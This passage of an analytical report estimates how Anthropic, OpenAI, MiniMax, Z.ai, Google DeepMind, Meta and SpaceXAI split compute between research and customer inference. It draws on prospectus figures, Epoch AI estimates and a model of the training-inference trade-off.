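Anthropic's later prospectus provides a better check, and figures drawn from it put the company's compute and infrastructure expense at roughly $7.3 billion for 2025. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, cites the prospectus for revenue of $4.585 billion that year, including $2.545 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that fourth-quarter revenue was 0.69 times compute and infrastructure expense, so the expense was about $3 billion. The annual estimate adds this to the $4.381 billion in expense that Sacra reports for the first nine months.

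That is $0.5 billion more than the press figures. Research's share would be 63 percent if the whole difference went to research and 56 percent if it all went to serving customers. Either way, Anthropic spent more on compute for research than for serving customers in 2025.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, so they are more reliable than anything leaked from OpenAI.

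MiniMax and Z.ai had high research shares partly because they sold so little. Epoch AI lists revenue of $53 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai. A company needs a certain amount of research to produce a competitive model, however many customers it has. With sales this low, even a modest research program would have used most of the compute.

MiniMax and Z.ai also published most of their models, so anyone can run them on other chips at no cost to the two companies. That inference does not appear in their accounts, whereas closed developers such as Anthropic pay for nearly all the inference their models perform. Comparing the percentages therefore overstates how much the developers differ in the use of their models relative to the research behind them.

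The cost of serving free users could be missing here too. Epoch AI's breakdown includes $86 million for MiniMax and $48 million for Z.ai in expenses other than compute and staff. If all of this had paid for unrecorded customer inference, research's share would still be 53 percent at MiniMax and 76 percent at Z.ai. Some of it must have gone to marketing and offices, so the true shares are higher. Z.ai's own hardware is harder to adjust for, because the company could have used it for research, customers or both.

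### What Anthropic's 2026 prospectus discloses

Anthropic's Form S-1, the prospectus a company must file to sell shares to the American public, lists compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 and $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone. Anthropic also reports revenue divided by this expense and calls the ratio "compute efficiency".

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Ratio |
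|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

The expense for the fourth quarter of 2025 is calculated from the ratio. The expense and ratio for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated by subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals. The ratio was 1.82 for the first half of 2026, and the often-quoted 2.08 is for the second quarter alone. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) calls compute Anthropic's largest operating expense.

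The ratio of revenue to compute spending can't be used to work out how that spending is divided between research and customers. If revenue is twice the compute bill, the company could be spending the entire bill on serving customers, at a gross margin of 50 percent, or it could be spending very little on them and nearly all of it on research. Sacra also notes that the compute expense covers more than serving customer requests and does not establish a gross margin.

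Reports of the filing give some evidence of how the bill was divided between research and serving customers, but it is weaker than the evidence for the total. The total is an accounting figure, while Downing describes the share spent on serving customers, less than a third of the first-half bill, as an estimate.

A reported profit margin makes the estimate more precise. 许, in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, covers a discussion of the prospectus by analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centers. They put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85 percent. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, connects the same percentage with the filing. At that margin, serving customers costs 15 cents for each dollar of revenue:

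first half of 2026: $16.286 billion × 0.15 = $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of compute expense

third quarter of 2026: $16.956 billion × 0.15 = $2.5 billion, or 26 percent of compute expense

The first result fits Downing's "less than a third". A share that low would require a margin above about 82 percent. SemiAnalysis may well have used the same disclosure, so the match is more a check of consistency than independent confirmation. The result is sensitive to the margin, as the following table shows.

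| Assumed gross margin on inference | Research's share, first half of 2026 | Research's share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 54% | 57% |
| 80% | 64% | 66% |
| 85% | 73% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% | 83% |

These percentages assume that the direct cost of serving customers is all compute and that the compute and infrastructure line includes all of it. If some of the 15 cents paid for support staff, research's share was higher. The table also applies each margin to both periods, although the real margin may have changed.

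Another assumption is that everything not spent on paying customers went to research. Some of that money probably paid for idle chips, general infrastructure and Claude models used by Anthropic's sales and legal staff. The gross margin may also leave out the cost of inference for free users, as OpenAI's seems to. An extra $1 billion for free users in the first half would lower research's share from 73 to about 62 percent. But if Downing's "less than a third" includes free users, they could add at most about $0.5 billion, and research's share would be at least two thirds.

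Finally, the table shows shares of spending, which can differ from shares of capacity because Anthropic paid more for some chips than others. Sacra reports that the company attributed its lower margin in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. If Anthropic used all of this compute in that quarter and paid 50 percent more per unit of capacity, research's 74 percent share of spending would correspond to between about 69 and 79 percent of capacity. The low figure assumes that only research used the expensive chips, and the high figure assumes that all customer requests ran on them.

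Anthropic can also distribute work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, using software that Forlini describes. It could therefore be running inference on whichever chips serve customers most cheaply, in which case inference's share of spending would be a poor guide to its share of computing capacity.

Even with these uncertainties, customers are unlikely to have received most of Anthropic's compute in the first nine months of 2026. For their share to have been half in the first six months, the gross margin would have to be about 73 percent, or Anthropic would have to have spent about $2 billion on free users in that period.

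### How Anthropic's research share rose while revenue grew

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Tully. Despite this growth, the share of the company's compute that went to research rather than to serving customers appears to have risen from about 60 percent in 2025 to about 73 percent.

Research compute cost about $6.5 billion in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. Customer inference cost about $2.4 billion in the same six months, compared with $2.7 billion in all of the previous year. At annual rates, research spending rose 3.2-fold and customer inference spending rose 1.8-fold.

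Customer inference could grow so much more slowly than revenue because each dollar spent on it brought in much more revenue than before. A dollar of inference brings in $1.67 of revenue at a gross margin of 40 percent and $6.67, four times as much, at 85 percent. 许 reports a similar rise in inference revenue per megawatt of electrical power, from about $16 million in 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026. The analysts credit better hardware, more efficient systems and more capable models.

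Part of the apparent rise in research's share could still come from comparing different kinds of evidence. The 2025 margin comes from projections in the press, while the 2026 margin comes from analysts reading a prospectus, and the two calculations may have treated free users differently. Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because second-quarter revenue grew 1,368 percent from a year earlier while compute expense grew 300 percent.

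### Models served through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Cloud providers also resell access to developers' models and run the inference in their own data centers. Counting this inference as part of a developer's compute raises both the total and the share that goes to customers. Anthropic's compute figures include it because Anthropic pays for the chips, while OpenAI's probably exclude it, since OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales since a renegotiation in April 2026, which strengthens the case for leaving this compute out of OpenAI's total.

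Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's sales through cloud providers from the money Anthropic passed on to them. Anthropic reportedly gives the providers about half of its gross margin on these sales. With a margin between 40 and 80 percent, the providers would receive 20 to 40 percent of the revenue. They received $360 million in 2025, so the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, which is 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue. It concludes that cloud partners ran inference equal to about 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute. The figure would be about 16 percent if sales were $1.8 billion.

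The arrangements became more important in 2026. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, according to the SemiAnalysis discussion that 许 covers. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's chips for running OpenAI models equaled a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet at the end of 2025. The table below shows how including or excluding this compute changes research's share. It assumes that sales through partners need as much compute per dollar as direct sales, and that a unit of compute costs the same everywhere.

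| Developer and period | Research's share without partners' inference | Research's share with partners' inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 49% | 39% (high estimate of partners' inference) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 67% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 84% | 73% |

In 2025, Anthropic's research share was 18 percentage points higher than OpenAI's if partners' inference is excluded for both companies. If it is included for both, the gap was between 11 and 21 points, depending on how much inference Microsoft ran. The usual comparison, 49 percent for OpenAI and 60 percent for Anthropic, mixes the two methods and can understate the gap.

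The column that includes partners' inference is the better measure of how much compute goes to running a developer's models, and the column without it is more useful for seeing how the developer divides the chips it controls.

### What the shares mean in chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, and that Anthropic's was about two thirds the size of OpenAI's at the end of the year. The table below shows the size of each fleet multiplied by research's share of spending in the same year. The results are rough because the spending share is an average for the year, while the fleet size is a count on the last day.

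| Developer and date | Fleet in H100-equivalents | 90% interval for the fleet | Implied research capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 384,000 | 276,000 to 485,000 | 275,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 850,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 720,000 |

OpenAI's research capacity roughly tripled in 2025, even though research's share fell by about 22 percentage points. Research spending rose by only about 60 percent, partly because much of the new capacity arrived during the year and so added less than a full year of spending, and partly because newer chips provide more computing per dollar.

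Anthropic's fleet is harder to estimate than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and has not disclosed its total power. Epoch AI started from the 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic in OpenAI's memo to investors. It assumed that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of this power and provided 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. Multiplying the weighted average of about 865 per megawatt by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

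The estimate depends little on the mix of chips, since raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20 to 80 percent lowers it by only 15 percent. The power figure is less reliable because it is a competitor's estimate. Data centers provide some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that a campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. A second site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, probably served Anthropic as well. Anthropic also rented many Google and Nvidia chips, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible.

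Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it estimated Anthropic's computing capacity from spending. Anthropic's reported cloud bills of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025 imply that it was spending about $3.6 billion a year by the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 145,000 to 298,000. Compared with the estimate for the end of 2025, this implies that the fleet grew nearly sixfold in a year, although part of that increase could come from the different methods used for the two estimates.

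Anthropic devoted a larger share of its computing power to research than OpenAI did, so the gap between them was smaller in research capacity than in total capacity. On the middle estimates, Anthropic had 68 percent of OpenAI's total capacity but about 84 percent of its research capacity. The intervals are wide enough that Anthropic could have had more research capacity than OpenAI. But if the payments to Microsoft in OpenAI's accounts were all for research compute, OpenAI's research capacity was closer to one million H100-equivalents and its lead was larger.

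The available figure for OpenAI's 2026 compute spending is a total, with no breakdown between research and serving customers. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, around three times its 2025 budget. Research would receive $25 billion if it kept half of the total, or about $17 billion if its share fell to a third, which would still be twice as much as in 2025. OpenAI would spend less on research compute than in 2025 only if research's share fell below 16 percent.

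## Laboratories inside Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so leaks and filings can reveal what each pays for compute. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of the Grok models) get most of their chips from a parent company, so outsiders have no comparable spending figures.

At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the parent company first divides its chips among its businesses, and the AI laboratory then divides its share between research and customers. Research therefore competes for chips with uses that OpenAI and Anthropic do not have. Google rents chips to other companies, Meta uses them to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and SpaceX leases them to rival AI developers.

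The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of the three laboratories' computing power, in H100-equivalents. The figures include inference for the laboratories' own products and exclude chips that their parent companies rent to others.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 1,010,000 to 2,550,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,640,000 |
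| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 |

The interval is narrowest for SpaceXAI because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips its main data centers hold, and Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory had sole use of them until May 2026. For the other two laboratories, most of the uncertainty is about how much computing power the parent company allocates to them. Even the boundary between laboratory and parent is unclear, since some of DeepMind's research may improve Google's advertising systems.

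### How much of Google's compute goes to DeepMind

Google discloses one figure about its allocation. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said at an investor conference in March 2026 that half or just over half of the company's machine learning compute would go to Google Cloud that year, according to a transcript from its parent company, Alphabet (2026). The split in 2025 was also about even. Google has not made clear whether it measures these shares in money, electrical power or computing capacity.

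Part of the half that goes to Cloud runs Google's own models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Cloud rents out chips but also sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. If a company's software sends a request to Gemini, the compute counts as Cloud. If a person uses the Gemini app or gets an AI summary above their search results, the compute counts in the other half, along with DeepMind's research.

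Epoch AI therefore estimated DeepMind's share of each half separately:

1.23 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips + 3.73 million of Google's own chips = about 5 million owned

5 million × 69 percent installed and running = about 3.4 million

DeepMind's share = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46 percent

3.4 million × 46 percent = about 1.58 million

The 35 percent is DeepMind's share of the Cloud half, and the 57 percent is its share of the rest. Both figures are largely guesses. Epoch AI kept the first figure fairly low because Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Anthropic's entire inference capacity was probably below one million H100-equivalents.

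A July 2026 statement by chief executive Sundar Pichai could point to a higher figure. *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026) quotes him as saying that even for most cloud customers, Google uses its chips mainly to run its own models. If Gemini took 60 percent of Cloud's compute instead of 35, DeepMind's total would be about 2 million. However, a few very large customers that rent chips directly, such as Anthropic, could still account for much of Cloud's compute, and Pichai spoke half a year after the date of the estimate.

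The evidence conflicts on how Google uses the half of its compute outside Cloud. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would leave only 10 percent for consumer use of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else. That is hard to believe because Meta, which has similar advertising revenue, uses a large part of its chips for recommendation systems.

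DeepMind's division of compute between research and customers is even less certain. Alphabet reported $16.76 billion in "Alphabet-level activities" expenses for 2025, mostly for shared AI research. If half of that paid for compute at $1 per H100-equivalent hour, DeepMind had nearly one million H100-equivalents for research. That would be somewhat more than OpenAI's estimated research capacity and nearly two thirds of DeepMind's total. Google probably pays less than $1, because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud provider's profit margin, so the same money would buy more compute. Epoch AI treats the figure as weak evidence, partly because nobody outside the company knows how much of the expense went to staff.

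### Google researchers' access to chips

A DeepMind experiment can lack chips even when the laboratory's total is large. In a Bloomberg News article carried by Advisor Perspectives in May 2026, current and former Google employees said that computing power had become scarce for anyone without a high-priority project. Some researchers felt that they were losing chips to paying customers, and Google's search and cloud businesses were also competing for chips.

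Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, noticed in 2025 that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded he could not get enough compute for it inside Google, and left to found a company called Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou, who left Google in 2024, thought it was devoting too little compute to post-training.

Dai also said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. In this case, the projects were competing for compute with another part of research. If the run produced a released model, compute for experiments fell, but total research compute may not have fallen.

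Google had earlier used something closer to a market. Researchers at Google Brain, then one of its two AI laboratories, received credits to buy chip time at a price that rose and fell with demand. They pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. Demis Hassabis, who leads the combined laboratory, told Fortune (2026) that even Google did not have enough compute for two such efforts. Individual researchers still share a pool of compute, but Dai said it shrinks while the company trains large models. Researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini.

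Most of the people named in the article had left Google, several of them to start companies, so they had reason to emphasize the limits they had faced there. They described their own access to computing power and gave no totals. A researcher with an unusual idea could have received less than before even if DeepMind's total nearly quadrupled in 2025, as Epoch AI's estimates imply. Google offered Anna Goldie more computing power to stay, which suggests it could find chips for a researcher it valued. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for balancing the needs of current customers against long-term research.

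### How Google decides

Ashkenazi described part of that process in March. Google adds up the demand from each business, asks what return to expect from the compute, and moves capacity if demand turns out differently. Some returns are near and fairly certain, while others are distant, as those from its self-driving car company Waymo were in earlier years. She described Gemini as a foundation for the whole company, which makes its return hard to compare with that of a cloud contract.

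In October 2026, Pichai said that DeepMind's research and frontier models have first claim on Google's compute, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Google's other businesses plan around that priority. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, 龙's Chinese account of the same interview, reports that Pichai called the priority non-negotiable and said Cloud was giving up short-term revenue because of it. Pichai added that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms.

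Pichai gave no figure for the revenue lost or the compute assigned to research. 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026) describes Google as moving some compute from Cloud to frontier research, but Cloud's revenue in the second quarter was 82 percent higher than a year earlier. Cloud is probably getting more compute than before but less than it could sell.

Pichai's statement is compatible with the researchers' complaints, because a company can put its next frontier model ahead of cloud customers, and cloud customers ahead of an experiment that has little to do with that model. Pichai was also responding to suggestions that Google had given up competing at the frontier, so he had reason to stress its commitment to research.

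### Meta's recommendation systems

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's total. Many of these chips train and run recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram. Some of these systems use large transformers, the same type of neural network as a language model, which Meta has trained on thousands of chips. The recommendation systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so each chip Meta gives its AI laboratory could otherwise have helped sell advertising.

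In mid-2025, commentators on an industry podcast estimated that recommendation systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to its AI laboratory. Neither figure is an official disclosure, and the laboratory's share of new chips can differ from its share of the whole fleet. Epoch AI used a middle estimate of about 52 percent for the laboratory, with a range of 33 to 81 percent.

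Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes recommendations, rather than to generative AI. This is limited evidence of how Meta divides its chips, because the core business also spends on things other than AI. In an example based on Epoch AI's, 70 percent of capital spending goes to AI of all kinds and 51 percent goes to the core business. The 30 percent that is not for AI belongs to the core business, which leaves 21 percent for recommendation systems. That is only 30 percent of the AI spending, and generative AI receives the other 70 percent.

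Later that year, Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers from competitors. It also spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the new laboratory more compute per researcher than any other. A laboratory with few researchers could meet that promise without having the most total compute.

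Meta also agreed to rent chips from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. The reported contracts total about $7 billion to $8 billion a year, assuming the Oracle contract lasts six years. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 per H100-equivalent hour, $7.5 billion a year would pay for about 640,000 H100-equivalents. Little of this capacity was running by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that the portion already running went entirely to the laboratory. If all the rented capacity did, the laboratory's compute would grow by nearly two thirds, with no change in how Meta divides its own chips.

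Given these changes, frontier AI's share of Meta's compute has probably risen since mid-2025, but the size of the increase is unclear. Meta may also have had more chips than it could use. Epoch AI thought Meta might begin selling capacity in 2026, and a July headline on 每经网 cited Wall Street analysts as saying that Meta had surplus compute but the market as a whole did not.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

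SpaceX, which acquired xAI, went further than Google or Meta by leasing much of its main AI site to a direct competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic access to chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its data centers near Memphis. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

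SpaceX could have used these chips for its own research. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the American securities regulator it could easily lease the capacity to others or use it for its own models if the agreements ended. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period. The short notice lets the company take the chips back if its own laboratory needs them.

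However, the lease may not have taken chips from any experiment SpaceXAI was running. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), SpaceX's prospectus describes the lease as a way to earn money from unused capacity. If the chips were idle, SpaceXAI was short of something other than compute, such as researchers or experiments worth running.

The price was also attractive for SpaceX. The agreements covered about 325,000 chips, including all of Colossus 1. If the chips outside Colossus 1 were GB200s, the total was about 520,000 H100-equivalents and the price was about $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour. That is more than twice what Epoch AI assumes Meta pays under its longer contracts from 2025. SpaceX (2026) said in its August earnings call that new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year.

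SpaceXAI probably had more compute after the lease than at the end of 2025, because SpaceX was building so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Subtracting 520,000 leaves about 900,000 for SpaceXAI, compared with 635,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for SpaceXAI is 1.1 million, because it subtracts only Colossus 1.

In the following months, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, and the startup Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) reports another contract with an unnamed customer for $1.11 billion a month from December. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026) puts SpaceX's total rentals at $41.1 billion a year,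 which matches the sum of the four contracts if Anthropic's is counted at its original rate.

Anthropic has since agreed to pay much more. Cape Fear Advisors report from its prospectus that the monthly price will rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. SpaceX would then collect about $5.3 billion a month from the four contracts, or $4.2 billion if the unnamed customer is Anthropic itself. At the price Google pays per unit of capacity, that would buy 1.3 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's forecast implies that the two sites will hold about 2.1 million by early 2027. SpaceXAI would be left with 500,000 to 800,000, roughly what it had at the end of 2025, even though the fleet would have more than tripled. This calculation is rough because the contracts may have different prices and SpaceX may build faster than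 forecast.

SpaceX has not publicly ranked these uses as Google has. In the August call, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was expanding its compute for Grok and for developers such as Google and Anthropic. The accounts provide only limited evidence of how SpaceXAI divides its own portion. In 2025, SpaceX's infrastructure and cloud computing costs rose by $1.44 billion under research and development and by $412 million under cost of revenue, so research and development accounted for 78 percent of the increase. These figures include the social network X and exclude depreciation on SpaceX's own chips.

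Other companies can use the compute they lease from SpaceX for research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $5 billion, or half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. Well over half of that expense probably went to research, so some of the leased chips very likely ran Anthropic's experiments or training.

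Anthropic's research therefore depends partly on a competitor's decisions. Under the amended agreements, either company can give notice to end one contract from January 2027 and the other from March, so SpaceX could take back the first chips in early April. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic has arranged a further $213.8 billion of capacity that depends on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side can cancel. Only $4.3 billion of this is expected by the end of September 2027.

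## Why training and inference might receive similar amounts

A developer with a fixed supply of chips gets the most from them by moving compute to whichever use gains most from one more unit. Each further unit usually adds less than the one before, so the developer should stop when the last unit is worth the same in every use. For a total C divided between research R and customer inference I, the best division satisfies:

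R + I = C

value of the last unit of R = value of the last unit of I

The rule equalizes the value of the last units, but the amounts can still be very different.

The value of customer inference is mostly immediate profit. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, while the compute cost $10 million to $15 million. These figures are averages, and another megawatt earns $50 million only if customers are waiting for capacity at the current price. If everyone willing to pay that price already has service, the extra megawatt earns nothing until the developer cuts the price or finds new customers.

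Research brings profit later, and the amount depends on how long a model stays ahead. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development, including pay, in the four months before the release. On those figures, the profit did not cover the spending, so OpenAI must have expected the research to help later models or to protect its position against competitors.

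Competitive position can matter more than the profit from any one model, because a developer that stops improving loses its existing customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. A developer may also value research that serves its mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose has no market price, and it could lead the company to favor safety experiments over finishing its next model sooner.

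Outsiders cannot observe any of these values directly, but they can try to estimate the division using two arguments based on more general features of the technology and the business.

### Trading training for inference

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with the apparent coincidence that a year of OpenAI's inference and the training of one large model needed similar amounts of compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year. Developers trained large models on around 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

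Epoch AI's explanation is that developers can trade training compute against inference compute. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In overtraining, a developer trains a smaller model on more data until it matches a larger one, which uses more compute in training but less for every later answer. Pruning, which removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least, also reduces the compute needed to run a model. Epoch AI also lists distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's output.

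Other techniques use more compute for inference so that less is needed for training. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and have a checker pick the best. Repeated sampling works best when answers are easy to check, as when a program can be run against tests.

Suppose a developer can multiply its training compute by 10^β and in return divide its inference compute by 10^α, and users notice no difference. If it now uses T for training and I for inference, a trade of size t changes the total to:

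total = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

If the current division is already the cheapest, a very small trade in either direction saves nothing. The derivative of the total at t = 0 must then be zero, which gives:

βT = αI

training's share = T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β)

Training and inference receive equal shares when α and β are equal. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can cut inference compute tenfold by increasing training compute tenfold, with the same quality of answers. Doing this once reduces the total from 101 units to 20, with 10 for each. Doing it again would bring the total back to 101, with 100 units for training and 1 for inference.

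The table below applies the formula to estimates of each technique's limits from a 2023 Epoch AI survey by Villalobos and Atkinson.

| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute | Training's share under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16 times more | 5 times less | 37% |
| Pruning | about 10 times more | about 10 times less | 50% |
| Search in game-playing models | 40 times less | 40 times more | 50% |
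| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10 times less | 28 times more | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more | 67% |

These shares are rough because the formula requires the rate of exchange at the developer's current position, while each technique's full range gives only an average rate. Still, they all lie between about a third and two thirds.

Epoch AI expects that neither training nor inference will use more than ten times as much compute as the other, so training could receive anywhere from about 9 to 91 percent of the combined total. If a tenfold increase in one can make up for a tenfold cut in the other, a 70 to 30 division takes only 9 percent more compute than an even split to produce answers of the same quality, while a 90 to 10 division takes 67 percent more. A developer would therefore have good reason to avoid an extreme division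 but little reason to correct a moderate imbalance.

### Experiments and the timing of training

In Epoch AI's formula, T is the compute used to train the model that customers use. Most research compute goes to other work, so the closest real-world measure of T is the cost of final training runs. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final runs and about $2 billion on inference, so training made up 20 percent of the combined cost. Training's share is about 40 percent for MiniMax and 60 percent for Z.ai, if their inference spending continued at the same rate for a full year. Training and inference are comparable in Epoch AI's loose sense, even though total research compute far exceeded inference at all three companies.

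Experiments can also save inference compute by finding algorithms that use less of it for each answer. But Epoch AI's table doesn't show how much inference compute experiments save, and their results can improve many later models as well as the current one. Their value also depends on how many good ideas remain untested. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling the labor, whether by people or AI, increases the progress gained from one more unit of research compute by about 46 percent. A developer would then want to move chips to research even if the trade-off between training and inference had not changed.

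The formula is also hard to check against company accounts, because it compares a model's training with all the inference the model will perform, while accounts compare the two within one year. Suppose a developer spends the same on training each model as on running it, but pays for the training a year before customers use the model. If inference triples every year, each year's training bill is three times that year's inference bill, and training's share is 75 percent. If the gap is four months instead of a year, the share is 59 percent. A fast-growing developer could therefore follow Epoch AI's rule and still appear to favor training.

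### Limits of the trade-off

According to Epoch AI, the formula requires only that the trade-off hold near the developer's current allocation. But a developer far from balance might run out of techniques before reaching it. If inference started at 10,000 times training, overtraining alone would leave 16 units of training and 2,000 of inference. The developer could add pruning and distillation, but eventually a smaller model would no longer be good enough. Epoch AI considers running out of techniques the most plausible way its conclusion could fail, though new ones could extend the range. Its analysis also leaves out the slower memory that can constrain inference, the falling price of compute and developers' uncertainty about demand.

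A more basic limitation is that Epoch AI holds the number of requests and the quality of the answers fixed, then looks for the way to provide them with the least compute. A developer can use the compute it saves to serve more customers instead. If each answer takes a tenth as much compute and customers respond to a lower price by asking for twenty times as many, inference compute doubles. The developer can also use the savings to build a better model, which is the purpose of most research.

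### How reasoning models change the calculation

Epoch AI made its argument before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) stresses that the effects of growth in inference depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or as part of training. Inference performed during reinforcement learning counts as training.

Reinforcement learning can also increase the inference that customers need. In a separate essay, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines, Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. The developer pays for those longer outputs every time someone uses the model. To that extent, more training calls for more inference, and vice versa. The formula does not apply here, because it assumes that extra training lets the developer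 use less inference.

Where training and inference can still replace each other, Ord's estimate implies that inference would get more compute. He compared charts of how OpenAI's o1 performed on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At those rates, the developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much inference. In Epoch AI's formula, that means α = 2 and β = 4, so reinforcement learning would get a third of the compute and inference two thirds.

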